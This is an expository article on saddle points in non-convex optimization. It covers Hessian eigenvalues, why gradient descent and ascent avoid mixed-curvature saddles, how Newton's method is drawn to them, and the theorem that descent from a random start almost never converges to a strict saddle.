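# Saddle points of mixed curvature and the convergence of gradient-based training

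## Gradients, curvature and what it means to converge

A saddle point of a function is a point where the slope is zero in every direction but which is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. It is named after the riding saddle, which curves up towards the horse's head and tail and down on either side. Saddle points matter in machine learning because engineers train neural networks by moving downhill on a function of many variables, and the usual methods compute each move from the local slope. The move is zero where the slope is zero, so a run that arrived exactly at a saddle point would stay there.

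Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points, rather than poor local minima, are the main obstacle to training in high dimensions. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random starting point almost never ends at a saddle point of the ordinary kind, and concluded that such points are of little concern. They can both be right, because Dauphin and colleagues were concerned with the time a method loses near a saddle, while Lee and colleagues were concerned with where it ends up.

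### The loss and the two updates

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list θ of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss f(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network performs with those parameters, usually an average of its errors over the training examples. With two parameters, one can picture the loss as a landscape, where the parameters give a position on the map and the loss is the height there. Networks have millions of parameters or more, so the picture is only an aid, but the definitions stay the same.

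The gradient ∇f(θ) is the list of the loss's partial derivatives, one for each parameter. Each is an ordinary derivative that treats all the other parameters as constants. For f(x, y) = x² − y², the gradient is (2x, −2y). It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and its length, the gradient norm, is the steepness in that direction. Gradient descent therefore steps the opposite way, again and again:

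θ ← θ − η∇f(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size, a positive number that scales every step. Gradient ascent uses the same rule with the sign reversed, θ ← θ + η∇f(θ). Ascent on f is the same as descent on −f, so the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* recommends maximising a function by flipping its sign and minimising the result. Flipping the sign turns every minimum into a maximum, but a saddle point remains a saddle point, with its upward and downward directions exchanged.

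As the learning rate η shrinks, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇f(θ), called gradient flow. Time t in the flow corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by η. For f(x) = ½x², each step of descent multiplies x by 1 − η, while the flow gives x(t) = x(0)e⁻ᵗ. Ten steps at η = 0.1 leave 35% of the starting value, and the flow leaves 37% at t = 1. The agreement breaks down when steps are long. At η = 3, each step of descent multiplies x by −2 and moves it further from the minimum, whereas the flow never raises the loss, because the loss changes at the rate −‖∇f‖² along it.

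### Curvature at a critical point

A critical point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, note that these are exactly the points that the descent update leaves unchanged, and the same holds for ascent. A run that starts exactly on a critical point therefore stays there, whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. The three differ in what happens to runs that start nearby, which depends on the curvature of the loss.

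For a function of one variable, curvature is the second derivative. For a function of n variables there are n² second derivatives, and the Hessian is the n × n matrix that holds them, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. If the second derivatives are continuous the matrix is symmetric, and a symmetric matrix has n mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it acts as multiplication by a plain number, the eigenvalue λ. Each eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss along its eigenvector. Near a critical point θ*, a small displacement with components v₁, …, vₙ along the eigenvectors gives

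f(θ* + v) ≈ f(θ*) + ½(λ₁v₁² + … + λₙvₙ²)

The first-order term is zero because the gradient is zero. The loss therefore curves upward along eigenvectors of the Hessian with positive eigenvalues and downward along those with negative eigenvalues.

The standard example of a saddle is the function x² − y² at the origin. Its second derivative is 2 in x and −2 in y, and its mixed derivative is 0, so the Hessian has rows (2, 0) and (0, −2). The eigenvalues are 2, along the x-axis, and −2, along the y-axis. Moving away from the origin, the function rises along the x-axis, falls at the same rate along the y-axis, and stays constant along the diagonals y = x and y = −x.

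The Hessian's eigenvectors do not always lie along the parameter axes. The function xy, whose Hessian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), is flat along both axes, so changing one parameter at a time from the origin reveals no curvature. But the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, along the diagonals x = y and x = −y, so the origin is a saddle point. The function is x² − y² halved and rotated by 45 degrees.

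The signs of the eigenvalues sort most critical points:

| Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Type of critical point | Example at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minimum | x² + y² |
| all negative | local maximum | −x² − y² |
| at least one positive and one negative | saddle of mixed curvature | x² − y² |
| some zero, the rest (if any) of one sign | undecided by the Hessian | x⁴ (minimum), x³ (saddle) |

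Saddles of mixed curvature differ in how many independent directions curve downward, which the index measures. Dauphin and colleagues define the index as the fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative, although mathematicians more often use their number. The saddle of x² − y² has index ½, a minimum has index 0, and a critical point with 30 negative eigenvalues among 1,000 has index 0.03.

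The meaning of "strict saddle" varies in the literature. *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) requires eigenvalues of both signs, which is mixed curvature. Lee and colleagues, whose usage the escape theorems follow, require only that at least one eigenvalue be negative, so their strict saddles include maxima such as the top of −x² − y². The looser definition is adequate for descent, which also leaves maxima. The difference matters for ascent, which settles at maxima but not at saddles of mixed curvature.

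### Critical points without curvature

The function x³ belongs in the undecided row of the table. Its derivative 3x² and second derivative 6x are both zero at x = 0. This point is neither a minimum nor a maximum, since the function is lower on the left and higher on the right, but the Hessian, here a single number, doesn't show this. From a small positive x, the update x − 3ηx² approaches zero slowly and never passes it: from x = 1 with η = 0.1, a hundred steps bring x to about 0.03. From any negative x, descent moves left indefinitely. A whole interval of starting points therefore leads to a point that is not a minimum, whereas on x² − y² only starting points exactly on the x-axis lead to the saddle.

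In two variables the classic case is the monkey saddle, x³ − 3xy², which has three ridges and three valleys, two for a monkey's legs and one for its tail. Valleys and ridges alternate every 60 degrees around the origin. The second derivatives are 6x, −6y and −6x, so every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin. At any other point, at distance r from the origin, the eigenvalues are 6r and −6r. The surface therefore has mixed curvature everywhere except at its one critical point, where it has none. Zero curvature at a saddle does not by itself determine whether a method converges there. Here, descent reaches the origin only along the crests of the three ridges, and from anywhere else it ends up in a valley.

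Anandkumar and Ge classify such points by how fast the function can decrease away from them. They call a critical point a local minimum of order p if, at every small enough distance r, the function drops below its value there by at most a fixed constant times r to the power p + 1. On the monkey saddle the largest drop at distance r is r³, so the origin is a local minimum of order 2 but not of order 3. Another of their examples, x²y + y², has a local minimum of order 3 but not of order 4 at the origin. Its Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and the function rises or stays constant at first along every straight line from the origin, but along the curve y = −x²/2 it equals −x⁴/4 and so decreases.

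A saddle whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue is called degenerate or non-strict. Like every minimum, it is a second-order stationary point, meaning that its gradient is zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. A point with a zero eigenvalue can also be a minimum. For example, the minima of (x² + y² − 1)² form a circle, and at each of them the curvature is 8 across the circle and 0 along it.

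### Three meanings of "fails to converge"

A method converges to a point when its parameter settings eventually stay within any given distance of that point, however small. People who say that a method "fails to converge" may mean that it does not converge to a particular critical point, that it does not converge at all, or that it appears to have converged when it has not.

Lee and colleagues discuss the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). With a small learning rate, descent reaches the saddle only from starts on the x-axis. This is the saddle's stable set under descent, the set of all starting points from which the method converges to it. From other starts, descent converges to one of the minima, unless it begins so far out that its steps overshoot and it diverges. Ascent reaches the same saddle only from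 the stretch of the y-axis between the two minima. Descent can therefore converge without converging to the saddle. A short calculation with the two eigenvalues shows why, and it applies to every saddle of mixed curvature.

Failure to converge to a saddle point is welcome when minimising a function, but it is a nuisance when the saddle is the goal. This is the case in min-max problems, where one group of parameters must lower a function while another raises it. Scientists in several fields also look for saddle points for their own sake, using special methods. *Convergence of high-index saddle dynamics for degenerate saddle points on critical manifolds* (2026) analyses one of these methods, high-index saddle dynamics.

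Gradient descent can also fail to converge to any point. The function x² − y² has no minimum. Starting from (1, 0.01) with η = 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2, and after fifty steps y is about 91 and the loss about −8,300. For this reason the theorem of Lee and colleagues allows for the loss to fall to minus infinity as well as for convergence to a minimum. A method can also cycle. Panageas and Piliouras give an example with learning rate 2, which can be checked on the function above with two minima. The update for x is then x − 2x = −x, so x flips between two values forever. Since ½x² is the same at both values, that part of the loss stays constant even though x keeps changing. Any learning rate between 0 and 2 removes the cycle in x.

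Gradient flow cannot overshoot, but it can still fail to converge by circling. *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture* (2024) cites the "Mexican hat" functions, on which the flow spirals towards a circle and comes near every point on it without converging to any of them. Łojasiewicz proved in 1984 that this cannot happen for analytic functions, which agree with a power series around each point. On such a function, any flow that stays bounded has finite length and converges to a single critical point. This guarantee applies to descent on one function. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks shows that when two players move simultaneously on xy, one minimising and the other maximising, infinitesimal steps circle the saddle forever.

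Real training may not settle in this sense either. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, ran gradient descent with the exact gradient over all the training data and found that the loss rose and fell over short periods but decreased over long ones. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) drops the assumption that the weights converge and studies statistics of the learned function that can settle even when the weights do not.

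In the remaining sense, "converged" means only that training appears to have finished. *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has no critical points. At x = 4 its slope is 0.0013, so gradient descent with η = 0.1 needs roughly 3,200 steps to get from 4 to 3, then only about 500 more to reach 0. Someone watching the first thousand steps would think the run had finished. Dauphin and colleagues argue that saddle points produce the same illusion because they are often surrounded by plateaus, regions of small curvature and high loss that look like local minima.

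The scale of a plot can also mislead. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) constructs a function of two variables whose slope has a local minimum of about 3.3. Methods that use the Hessian to search for critical points can stop there. Because the slope is so much larger at the start, it appears to fall to zero when plotted on a linear scale.

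A loss that has stopped falling is no better evidence of convergence than a small gradient. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked networks' weights during training and found that they kept making large movements through flat regions after the loss had apparently converged.

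## Why neither descent nor ascent settles at a mixed-curvature saddle

Near a critical point, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from that point along each eigenvector of the Hessian by a nearly constant factor. At a mixed-curvature saddle, some of these factors exceed 1, so the distance grows along those eigenvectors. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the step, so the distance grows along other eigenvectors instead.

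### The multiplier along each eigenvector

Let v = θ − θ* be the displacement from a critical point θ*. The gradient is zero at θ* and the Hessian H is its rate of change, so close to θ* the gradient is approximately Hv. A descent step therefore turns v into v − ηHv. The component of v along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ then changes by the rule

v ← (1 − ηλ)v

Each component evolves independently. Over t steps, descent multiplies its starting value by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ and ascent multiplies it by (1 + ηλ)ᵗ. When f is quadratic, the gradient equals Hv exactly, so these formulas hold at any distance from the saddle.

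For descent to converge from every nearby start, every component has to shrink to zero. This requires |1 − ηλ| < 1 for every eigenvalue λ, or equivalently 0 < ηλ < 2, so η must have the same sign as every λ. At a minimum with only positive eigenvalues, any positive η below 2/λ for the largest λ works. At a maximum with only negative eigenvalues, η must be negative, which makes the method ascent. A saddle of mixed curvature has eigenvalues of both signs, so a learning rate of either sign fails along the eigenvectors whose λ has the opposite sign.

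Changing the learning rate η does not stop the growth along a downward direction. With λ = −2, a rate of 0.25 gives a multiplier of 1.5, and a rate of 0.001 still gives 1.002. Lowering the rate during training does not help either, because every positive rate gives a multiplier above 1 and the product of such multipliers stays above 1. A large rate can also prevent convergence along an upward direction. On x² − y² with η = 1, x alternates between two values while y triples at every step. Gradient flow has no step size, but its components grow or shrink as e^(−λt), so the sign of λ again determines which happens. When λ = 0, the multiplier is exactly 1 and higher derivatives determine the behavior.

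Giving different directions different positive learning rates does not help either. All such schemes multiply the gradient by a preconditioner, which here is a fixed positive definite matrix (a symmetric matrix with only positive eigenvalues). *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) proves that a saddle remains a saddle after this change and gives the example of the function −(0.75x² + 2.5xy + 0.75y²), which has curvature −4 along the diagonal x = y and 1 along the diagonal x = −y. The preconditioner with rows (1.25, −0.75) and (−0.75, 1.25) halves the gradient along x = y and doubles it along x = −y, so descent behaves as if the curvatures were −2 and 2. Descent still shrinks the component along x = −y and grows the component along x = y, though now at comparable rates.

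The example follows from Sylvester's law of inertia, under which such a change preserves the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. *Computing Saddle Points in Stiff Problems* (2026) uses the law for the opposite purpose, to find a saddle with a given number of negative eigenvalues. Because of the law, a preconditioner can speed up the search without changing the target.

Gradient descent does converge to the saddle from some starting points, which together form its stable set. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, identify this set for a quadratic with no zero eigenvalues and a learning rate below 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. It contains every point reachable from the saddle by moving only along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. If at least one eigenvalue is negative, the set has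 lower dimension than the full space, so a starting point drawn at random lands in it with probability zero.

Lee and colleagues also compare descent near a saddle with power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Here the matrix is I − ηH, and its largest multiplier belongs to the most negative eigenvalue of H. A run leaving a saddle therefore turns towards the direction of steepest downward curvature. If two downward directions have curvatures −2 and −1 and η is 0.25, their multipliers are 1.5 and 1.25, and after twenty steps the first component has grown 38 times as much as the second.

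### Descent and ascent on x² − y²

The curvatures of x² − y² are 2 and −2, so with η = 1/4 a descent step multiplies x by 1 − ¼·2 = 0.5 and y by 1 + ¼·2 = 1.5. Suppose a run starts at (1, 0.001), very close to the x-axis:

| Step | x | y | Distance from the saddle | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.0034 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.017 | 0.019 | −0.0002 |
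| 12 | 0.00024 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.017 |
| 18 | 0.000004 | 1.48 | 1.48 | −2.18 |

For the first seven steps the run approaches the saddle. Its distance from the saddle and the gradient norm, which on this function is always twice that distance, both fall by a factor of more than 50. The loss barely changes between steps 4 and 12. Meanwhile y grows by half at each step, and once it is larger than x the run moves away. At step 18 y passes 1, and from there the loss falls without limit. If y had started at exactly zero, it would have stayed there, and x would have kept halving, so the run would have converged to the saddle.

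Ascent with the same learning rate multiplies x by 1.5 and y by 0.5 at each step. A run from (0.001, 1), close to the y-axis, mirrors the one in the table. It approaches the saddle until step 7, then moves away as x grows. By step 18 x has passed 1, and the function continues to rise without limit. From the original start (1, 0.001), ascent never approaches the saddle. By step 18 x is about 1,480 and y is about four billionths.

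So descent reaches the saddle only from the x-axis and ascent only from the y-axis, and the axes meet only at the saddle. The same division holds for any quadratic whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, when the step size η is small. At a saddle with 30 negative eigenvalues among 1,000, descent converges from a 970-dimensional set of starting points and ascent from a 30-dimensional set, and both sets have zero volume in the full space.

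### A saddle between two minima

A descent run that leaves the saddle of x² − y² has no minimum to stop at, but on ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² it can end at one of the two minima, (0, 1) and (0, −1). On the second function, a descent step multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η(1 − y²). The multiplier for y is constant on x² − y², but here it depends on y. It is close to 1 + η near the saddle, equals 1 at |y| = 1 and is less than 1 for |y| > 1, so y stops growing in magnitude when the run reaches a minimum.

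With η = 1/4 and the start (1, 0.001), y at first grows by about a quarter at each step. At step 20 the run is still close to the saddle, at roughly (0.003, 0.087), although its loss of −0.004 is most of the way from the starting value of 0.5 to the minimum of −0.25. y passes 0.5 at step 29 and 0.99 at step 37, where x is about 0.00002. The run from (1, −0.001) follows the mirror image of this path and ends at (0, −1), so a difference of 0.002 in the starting value of y determines which minimum the run reaches.

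At the minima the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so a descent step with η = 1/4 multiplies the two components of a small displacement by 0.75 and 0.5, and both shrink. Under ascent both components grow, so runs move away from the minima.

The x-axis is the saddle's whole stable set under gradient flow. Descent with a finite step can overshoot, so some other starts far from the saddle also converge to it. With η = 1/4, the multiplier for y is zero at y = ±√5 (about ±2.24), so a run starting there lands on the x-axis after one step and then converges to the saddle. A run starting near y = ±2.85 lands on ±√5 first and reaches the axis one step later. More such heights lie closer and closer to y = ±3, where y flips between 3 and −3 forever. Descent diverges when |y| > 3, and every other start with |y| between 0 and 3 ends at a minimum. The exceptional starts form separate horizontal lines with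 no area, so a random start still misses them. A theorem of Lee and colleagues extends this conclusion to a much wider class of functions.

### Newton's method converges to saddles

A method that divides by the curvature can converge to a saddle from all sides. Newton's method fits a quadratic to the function at the current point, using the gradient and the Hessian, and jumps to that quadratic's critical point:

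θ ← θ − H⁻¹∇f

Near a critical point, if the displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is v, the gradient's component in that direction is λv. Newton's method divides this component by λ and steps by −v, which cancels the displacement whether λ is positive or negative. On x² − y², one step from any start lands on the saddle. From (1, 0.001), the gradient is (2, −0.002). Dividing by the curvatures 2 and −2 gives (1, 0.001), and subtracting that from the start gives (0, 0), so the step moves uphill in the y-direction. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, describe this as a sign error, because dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the descent direction and makes the saddle an attractor.

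On the function with two minima, Newton's method sends x to zero in one step and turns y into 2y³/(3y² − 1). From y = 0.3, the next values are −0.074, 0.0008 and about minus one billionth. Every start with |y| below 1/√5, about 0.447, leads to the saddle. These starts fill a strip, whereas descent in this region reaches the saddle only from a line within it. Newton's method reliably goes to the minimum on the same side only when |y| is above 0.577, where the curvature in y turns positive. Between these two thresholds the outcome is erratic. From y = 0.5, for example, one step lands on the minimum on the opposite side.

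Dauphin and colleagues, who extended the work of Pascanu and colleagues, used this defect to collect critical points of a small network's loss, whatever their mix of curvatures. Gradient descent would have avoided most of these points. For a network trained on images of handwritten digits, the researchers ran 200 Newton searches, half starting near points that training had passed through and half from random weights.

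Newton's method can also be attracted to saddles when it is used to train a network. In *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method*, Rowan (2025) first tested the method on a toy problem, finding the point on a ring-shaped surface closest to the ring's centre. This problem has two minima, two maxima and four saddles, and in 25 runs from random starts the method showed no preference for the minima. Rowan then trained a network with 140 parameters to reproduce the curve 2 sin(4πx) between 0 and 1. In 9 of 10 runs, the method converged to a network whose output was zero everywhere. Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues there were tiny, and the rest were about evenly split between positive and negative, so the point was a saddle.

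A network that outputs zero can be a critical point because of the structure of its last layer. The output is a weighted sum of functions that the earlier layers compute. The loss's derivative with respect to each output weight is the overlap (the integral of the product) between the error and the matching function. The derivatives with respect to the earlier parameters all contain output weights as factors. All the derivatives therefore vanish if every output weight is zero and every function has zero overlap with the target. Newton's method repeatedly found such settings. It still reached the zero output in 4 of 5 runs with sine activations, and in 5 of 5 when the network was trained on a differential equation instead of a given curve. Adam, a common first-order method that combines momentum with a separate scale for each parameter, fitted the original curve without difficulty. These networks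 are tiny, and hardly anyone trains large networks with the exact Hessian because it requires too much computation. The experiments therefore confirm the mechanism in a network's loss but do not point to a hazard in ordinary training.

Rowan used Newton steps with damping, a common safeguard that keeps steps from becoming too large in flat directions. The experiment's update added 0.05 to every eigenvalue before dividing, then took only 5% of the resulting step. The multiplier along an eigenvector becomes 1 − 0.05λ/(λ + 0.05). This is 0.947 for λ = −1, so the saddle still attracts in that direction, and 1.0125 for λ = −0.01, so it repels weakly. Damping of this size reverses the attraction only in directions with curvature between about −0.05 and 0.

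Stronger damping restores descent in every direction if the added constant exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. But as Pascanu and colleagues point out, it also shortens the steps in other directions. If the most negative eigenvalue is −10, the constant must be above 10, and one step in a direction with curvature 0.1 then covers less than 1% of the distance to the critical point, whereas a pure Newton step would cover all of it.

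### Dividing by the absolute curvature

The saddle-free Newton method, which Dauphin and colleagues proposed for training networks, keeps Newton's rescaling but corrects its sign. It replaces H by |H|, the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the absolute values of the eigenvalues:

θ ← θ − η|H|⁻¹∇f

Along an eigenvector, dividing the gradient λv by |λ| gives v where the curvature is positive and −v where it is negative. Each step therefore multiplies the displacement v by 1 − η in every upward-curving direction and by 1 + η in every downward-curving one, so the saddle repels runs as it does under gradient descent, but at a rate that no longer depends on how strong the curvature is.

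The saddle-free method divides the gradient along each curvature direction by the absolute curvature, which matters when the curvatures differ in size. Dauphin and colleagues illustrate the method on 5x² − y², whose curvatures are 10 and −2. Descent must keep the learning rate η below 0.2, or x diverges. With η = 0.1, y grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and takes 38 steps to get from 0.001 past 1. The saddle-free method with η = 1 doubles y at each step and takes 10. If the downward curvature were −0.02, descent with η = 0.1 would take about 3,460 steps, and the saddle-free method would still take 10.

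Taking absolute values is an older idea than the method, and on its own it is only a rule of thumb near a critical point. Dauphin and colleagues gave a justification that also holds elsewhere. They look for the step that most reduces the linear approximation of the loss while keeping the difference between the linear and quadratic approximations within a set limit. For a step v, that difference is ½|vᵀHv|, which is awkward to work with but never exceeds ½vᵀ|H|v. Limiting this upper bound instead gives the saddle-free step, with the learning rate absorbing the constant.

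An exact saddle-free step needs the full Hessian, so for larger networks Dauphin and colleagues computed the step within a few hundred directions at a time. They also used damping, since dividing by an eigenvalue close to zero produces very large steps. They tested the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, with seven hidden layers. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small random batches of the data, stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to the saddle-free method at that point reduced the error to 0.57, against a previous best of 0.69. This does not prove that a saddle caused the stall, because dividing by |λ| also speeds up movement along a gently sloping valley with positive curvature. How well 1/|λ| works as a step length in real networks depends on their curvature where training slows down.

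Other second-order methods avoid Newton's sign error by not using negative curvature. Dauphin and colleagues argue that these methods cannot escape saddles because they ignore the only directions that lead away. This is true of a method whose step leaves out the downward directions, since the multiplier along them is then exactly 1. The argument is weaker for BFGS, which they also include. BFGS estimates the Hessian from successive gradients and keeps the estimate positive definite, so each step is a preconditioned gradient step, and a saddle still repels under any fixed positive definite preconditioner. Rowan repeated the ring problem with BFGS and with the saddle-free method, and under each method all 15 starts led to one of the two minima.

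### Alternating descent and ascent

No single learning rate brings gradient steps to a saddle, but two learning rates of opposite sign can do it together. Take one descent step of size h on a quadratic and follow it with one ascent step of the same size. Along an eigenvector the pair multiplies the distance from the saddle by

(1 − hλ)(1 + hλ) = 1 − h²λ²

On a quadratic, a descent step followed by an ascent step of the same size h multiplies the component along each eigenvector by 1 − h²λ², where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Because λ is squared, its sign doesn't matter. If no eigenvalue is zero and h is below √2/|λ| for the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, every component shrinks and the method converges to the saddle from every start. On x² − y² with h = 1/4, the descent step takes (1, 0.001) to (0.5, 0.0015), and the ascent step takes that to (0.75, 0.00075). Each pair of steps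 multiplies both coordinates by 0.75, so 24 pairs reduce them about a thousandfold. With h = 1/2, the first pair reaches the saddle.

On a quadratic, one such pair of descent and ascent steps is equivalent to a single descent step of size h² on ½‖∇f‖². The gradient of this function is H∇f = H²v, where v is the displacement from the critical point, so the step multiplies the component of v along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − h²λ². Because H² has no negative eigenvalues, the saddles, minima and maxima of f are all minima of ½‖∇f‖². Alternating descent and ascent is therefore no more selective than Newton's method about which kind of critical point it finds.

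Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, use the same cancellation on min-max problems, where conventional schedules of positive steps can make the iterates circle the solution or spiral away from it. They compare it to parallel parking, in which a car moves forward and then back at slightly different angles and ends up a little to the side. For functions that are not quadratic, the pair of steps still moves approximately along −H∇f, but the method can fail entirely. Their counterexample equals ½x² between −1 and 1 and continues as a straight line on either side. On the straight parts the gradient is constant, so the ascent step exactly undoes the descent step and a run that starts there makes no progress. Shugart and Altschuler also expect the method to be sensitive to gradient errors, because each pair takes two opposing steps of order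 h for a net movement of order h².

A method can also choose the sign of the step separately for each eigenvector. High-index saddle dynamics ascends along the k eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, for a chosen k, and descends along the others. At a saddle with exactly k negative eigenvalues, the multiplier is 1 − η|λ| in every direction, so every component shrinks if η is small enough. On x² − y² with k = 1 and η = 1/4, both coordinates halve at each step. Unlike Newton's method, high-index saddle dynamics moves away from critical points that don't have exactly k negative eigenvalues. Near a minimum, for example, ascent along the lowest eigenvector drives the run away.

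But the method must track those k eigenvectors as it moves. *Hybrid Newton-BFGS high-index saddle dynamics for accelerating saddle-point searches* (2026) speeds up the ascent part by dividing the gradient by the absolute values of the tracked eigenvalues. Far from the target saddle, some of these eigenvalues may be positive, and dividing by the eigenvalues themselves, as Newton's method does, would then turn the uphill step into a downhill one. The absolute value prevents this, just as it keeps the saddle-free Newton step pointing downhill where the curvature is negative.

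## The theorem that descent almost never ends at a strict saddle

On a quadratic, gradient descent converges to a saddle only if it starts in a subspace of lower dimension, which a random start misses with probability one. Most losses resemble a quadratic only near a critical point, but training can start anywhere. In 2016 Lee and colleagues proved that, for more general losses, gradient descent from a random start still has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle.

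Their theorem concerns a function f whose second derivatives are continuous and whose Hessian eigenvalues are at most L in absolute value. If descent uses a constant learning rate η below 1/L, the starting points from which it converges to a given strict saddle form a set of volume zero, like a curve in the plane or a surface in three-dimensional space. Descent therefore has probability zero of converging to that saddle if its starting point is drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform distribution.

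Ascent on f is descent on −f, which has the same bound L, so the theorem also shows that ascent almost never converges to a critical point with a positive eigenvalue. So from a random start, both descent and ascent almost never converge to a saddle of mixed curvature.

### The proof

One descent step is the map g(θ) = θ − η∇f(θ). A strict saddle is a fixed point of g because the gradient there is zero. The derivative of g at the saddle is I − ηH, whose eigenvalues are the multipliers 1 − ηλ. At least one λ is negative, so at least one multiplier exceeds 1, which makes the saddle an unstable fixed point.

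By the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about maps applied repeatedly, every unstable fixed point has a ball B around it and a smooth surface W through it such that every run that stays in B forever lies on W. At the fixed point, W is tangent to the eigenvectors whose multipliers are at most 1 in absolute value. For descent with η below 1/L, these are the eigenvectors with λ ≥ 0. At least one λ is negative, so W has at most n − 1 dimensions in an n-dimensional space and therefore has zero volume. For x² − y², W is the x-axis, and for other functions it can be curved.

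A run that converges to the saddle may start outside B, but from some step T onwards it must stay in B and therefore lie on W. So T steps of g take its starting point to a point on W. The horizontal lines of exceptional starts on ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² arise this way, with the x-axis as W.

The proof therefore needs to exclude maps that collapse a region onto a surface, and the limit on the learning rate does this. If g sent two different points a and b to the same place, then a − b would equal η(∇f(a) − ∇f(b)), which is at most ηL times as long as a − b. This is impossible because ηL is below 1. Every multiplier 1 − ηλ is positive at every point, so the derivative of g is invertible everywhere and g has a differentiable inverse. Such an inverse can stretch a small region only by a finite factor, so it sends sets of volume zero to sets of volume zero. For each T, the set of points that reach W in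 exactly T steps therefore has volume zero, and so does the union of these sets over T = 0, 1, 2, ...

That settles the matter for one saddle and for any countable set of saddles, but some functions have uncountably many. Panageas and Piliouras give the example 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, which equals (2x − 1)(y + z − 1) − 1, so it is the saddle xy stretched along a line. Every point (½, w, 1 − w) is a strict saddle, with eigenvalues 2√2, 0 and −2√2. Adding up the stable sets no longer works, because an uncountable union of thin sets can fill space, as parallel lines fill a plane.

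Panageas and Piliouras solved this by using Lindelöf's lemma to cover all the saddles with countably many of the balls B. Each ball has a single surface W that contains every run staying in the ball, whichever saddle in the ball the run approaches. Countably many surfaces are therefore enough for all the saddles.

The argument does not require g to be a gradient step. In 2017, Lee and colleagues proved the result for any differentiable update whose derivative is invertible everywhere, and applied it to block coordinate descent (which updates one group of parameters at a time), mirror descent (a variant of gradient descent with a different measure of distance) and other methods. The result does not cover Newton's method, because the derivative of Newton's update is the zero matrix at a saddle whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalues.

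### Saddles that are not strict

On x³ the multiplier at the critical point is 1 − η·0 = 1, so the surface W can have the same dimension as the space itself. Here it does, so descent converges to the point from a whole interval. The same can happen at a saddle where the function curves upward in one direction. On x² − y³, descent shrinks x and moves a small negative y up towards zero, so every start near the saddle with y < 0 converges to it.

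Such saddles are exceptional in the sense that adding a linear term to the function almost always removes them. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, recall the classical argument that, for almost every choice of this term, each critical point of the new function is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. For example, adding −vx to x³ gives a function with no critical point when v is negative. When v is positive, it has a minimum at √(v/3) and a maximum at −√(v/3), both with non-zero curvature. It has a degenerate critical point only when v = 0.

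But a network's loss is not drawn at random, and its structure can produce the cases that a random tilt would remove. Davis and Drusvyatskiy themselves warn that concrete problems must still be checked. Researchers have checked several, including principal component analysis, dictionary learning, low-rank matrix factorisation and some simple neural networks. An efficient general test is unlikely to exist, because deciding whether a degenerate critical point is a local minimum is NP-hard. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that gradient flow also avoids some degenerate saddles of analytic functions.

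### How large the learning rate can be

The condition that η stay below 1/L assumes that the curvature has a bound L. Even cubic polynomials have no such bound, and neither do deep networks with the ReLU activation max(0, x) and the usual cross-entropy loss. Panageas and Piliouras partly removed this limitation by restricting the theorem to a convex region that the update never leaves. For the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², whose curvature is unbounded, they use the rectangle with |x| < 1 and |y| < 2. The curvature there is at most 11, and a step with η = 1/12 keeps every point inside, so the theorem applies within the rectangle.

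The theorem is false without some condition on the learning rate η. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, construct a smooth function that equals ½(x² − y²) within distance 1 of the origin and ½(x² + y²) beyond distance 2, with a smooth transition between. With η = 1, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is zero in both directions beyond distance 2, so every start in that region lands exactly on the saddle in one step.

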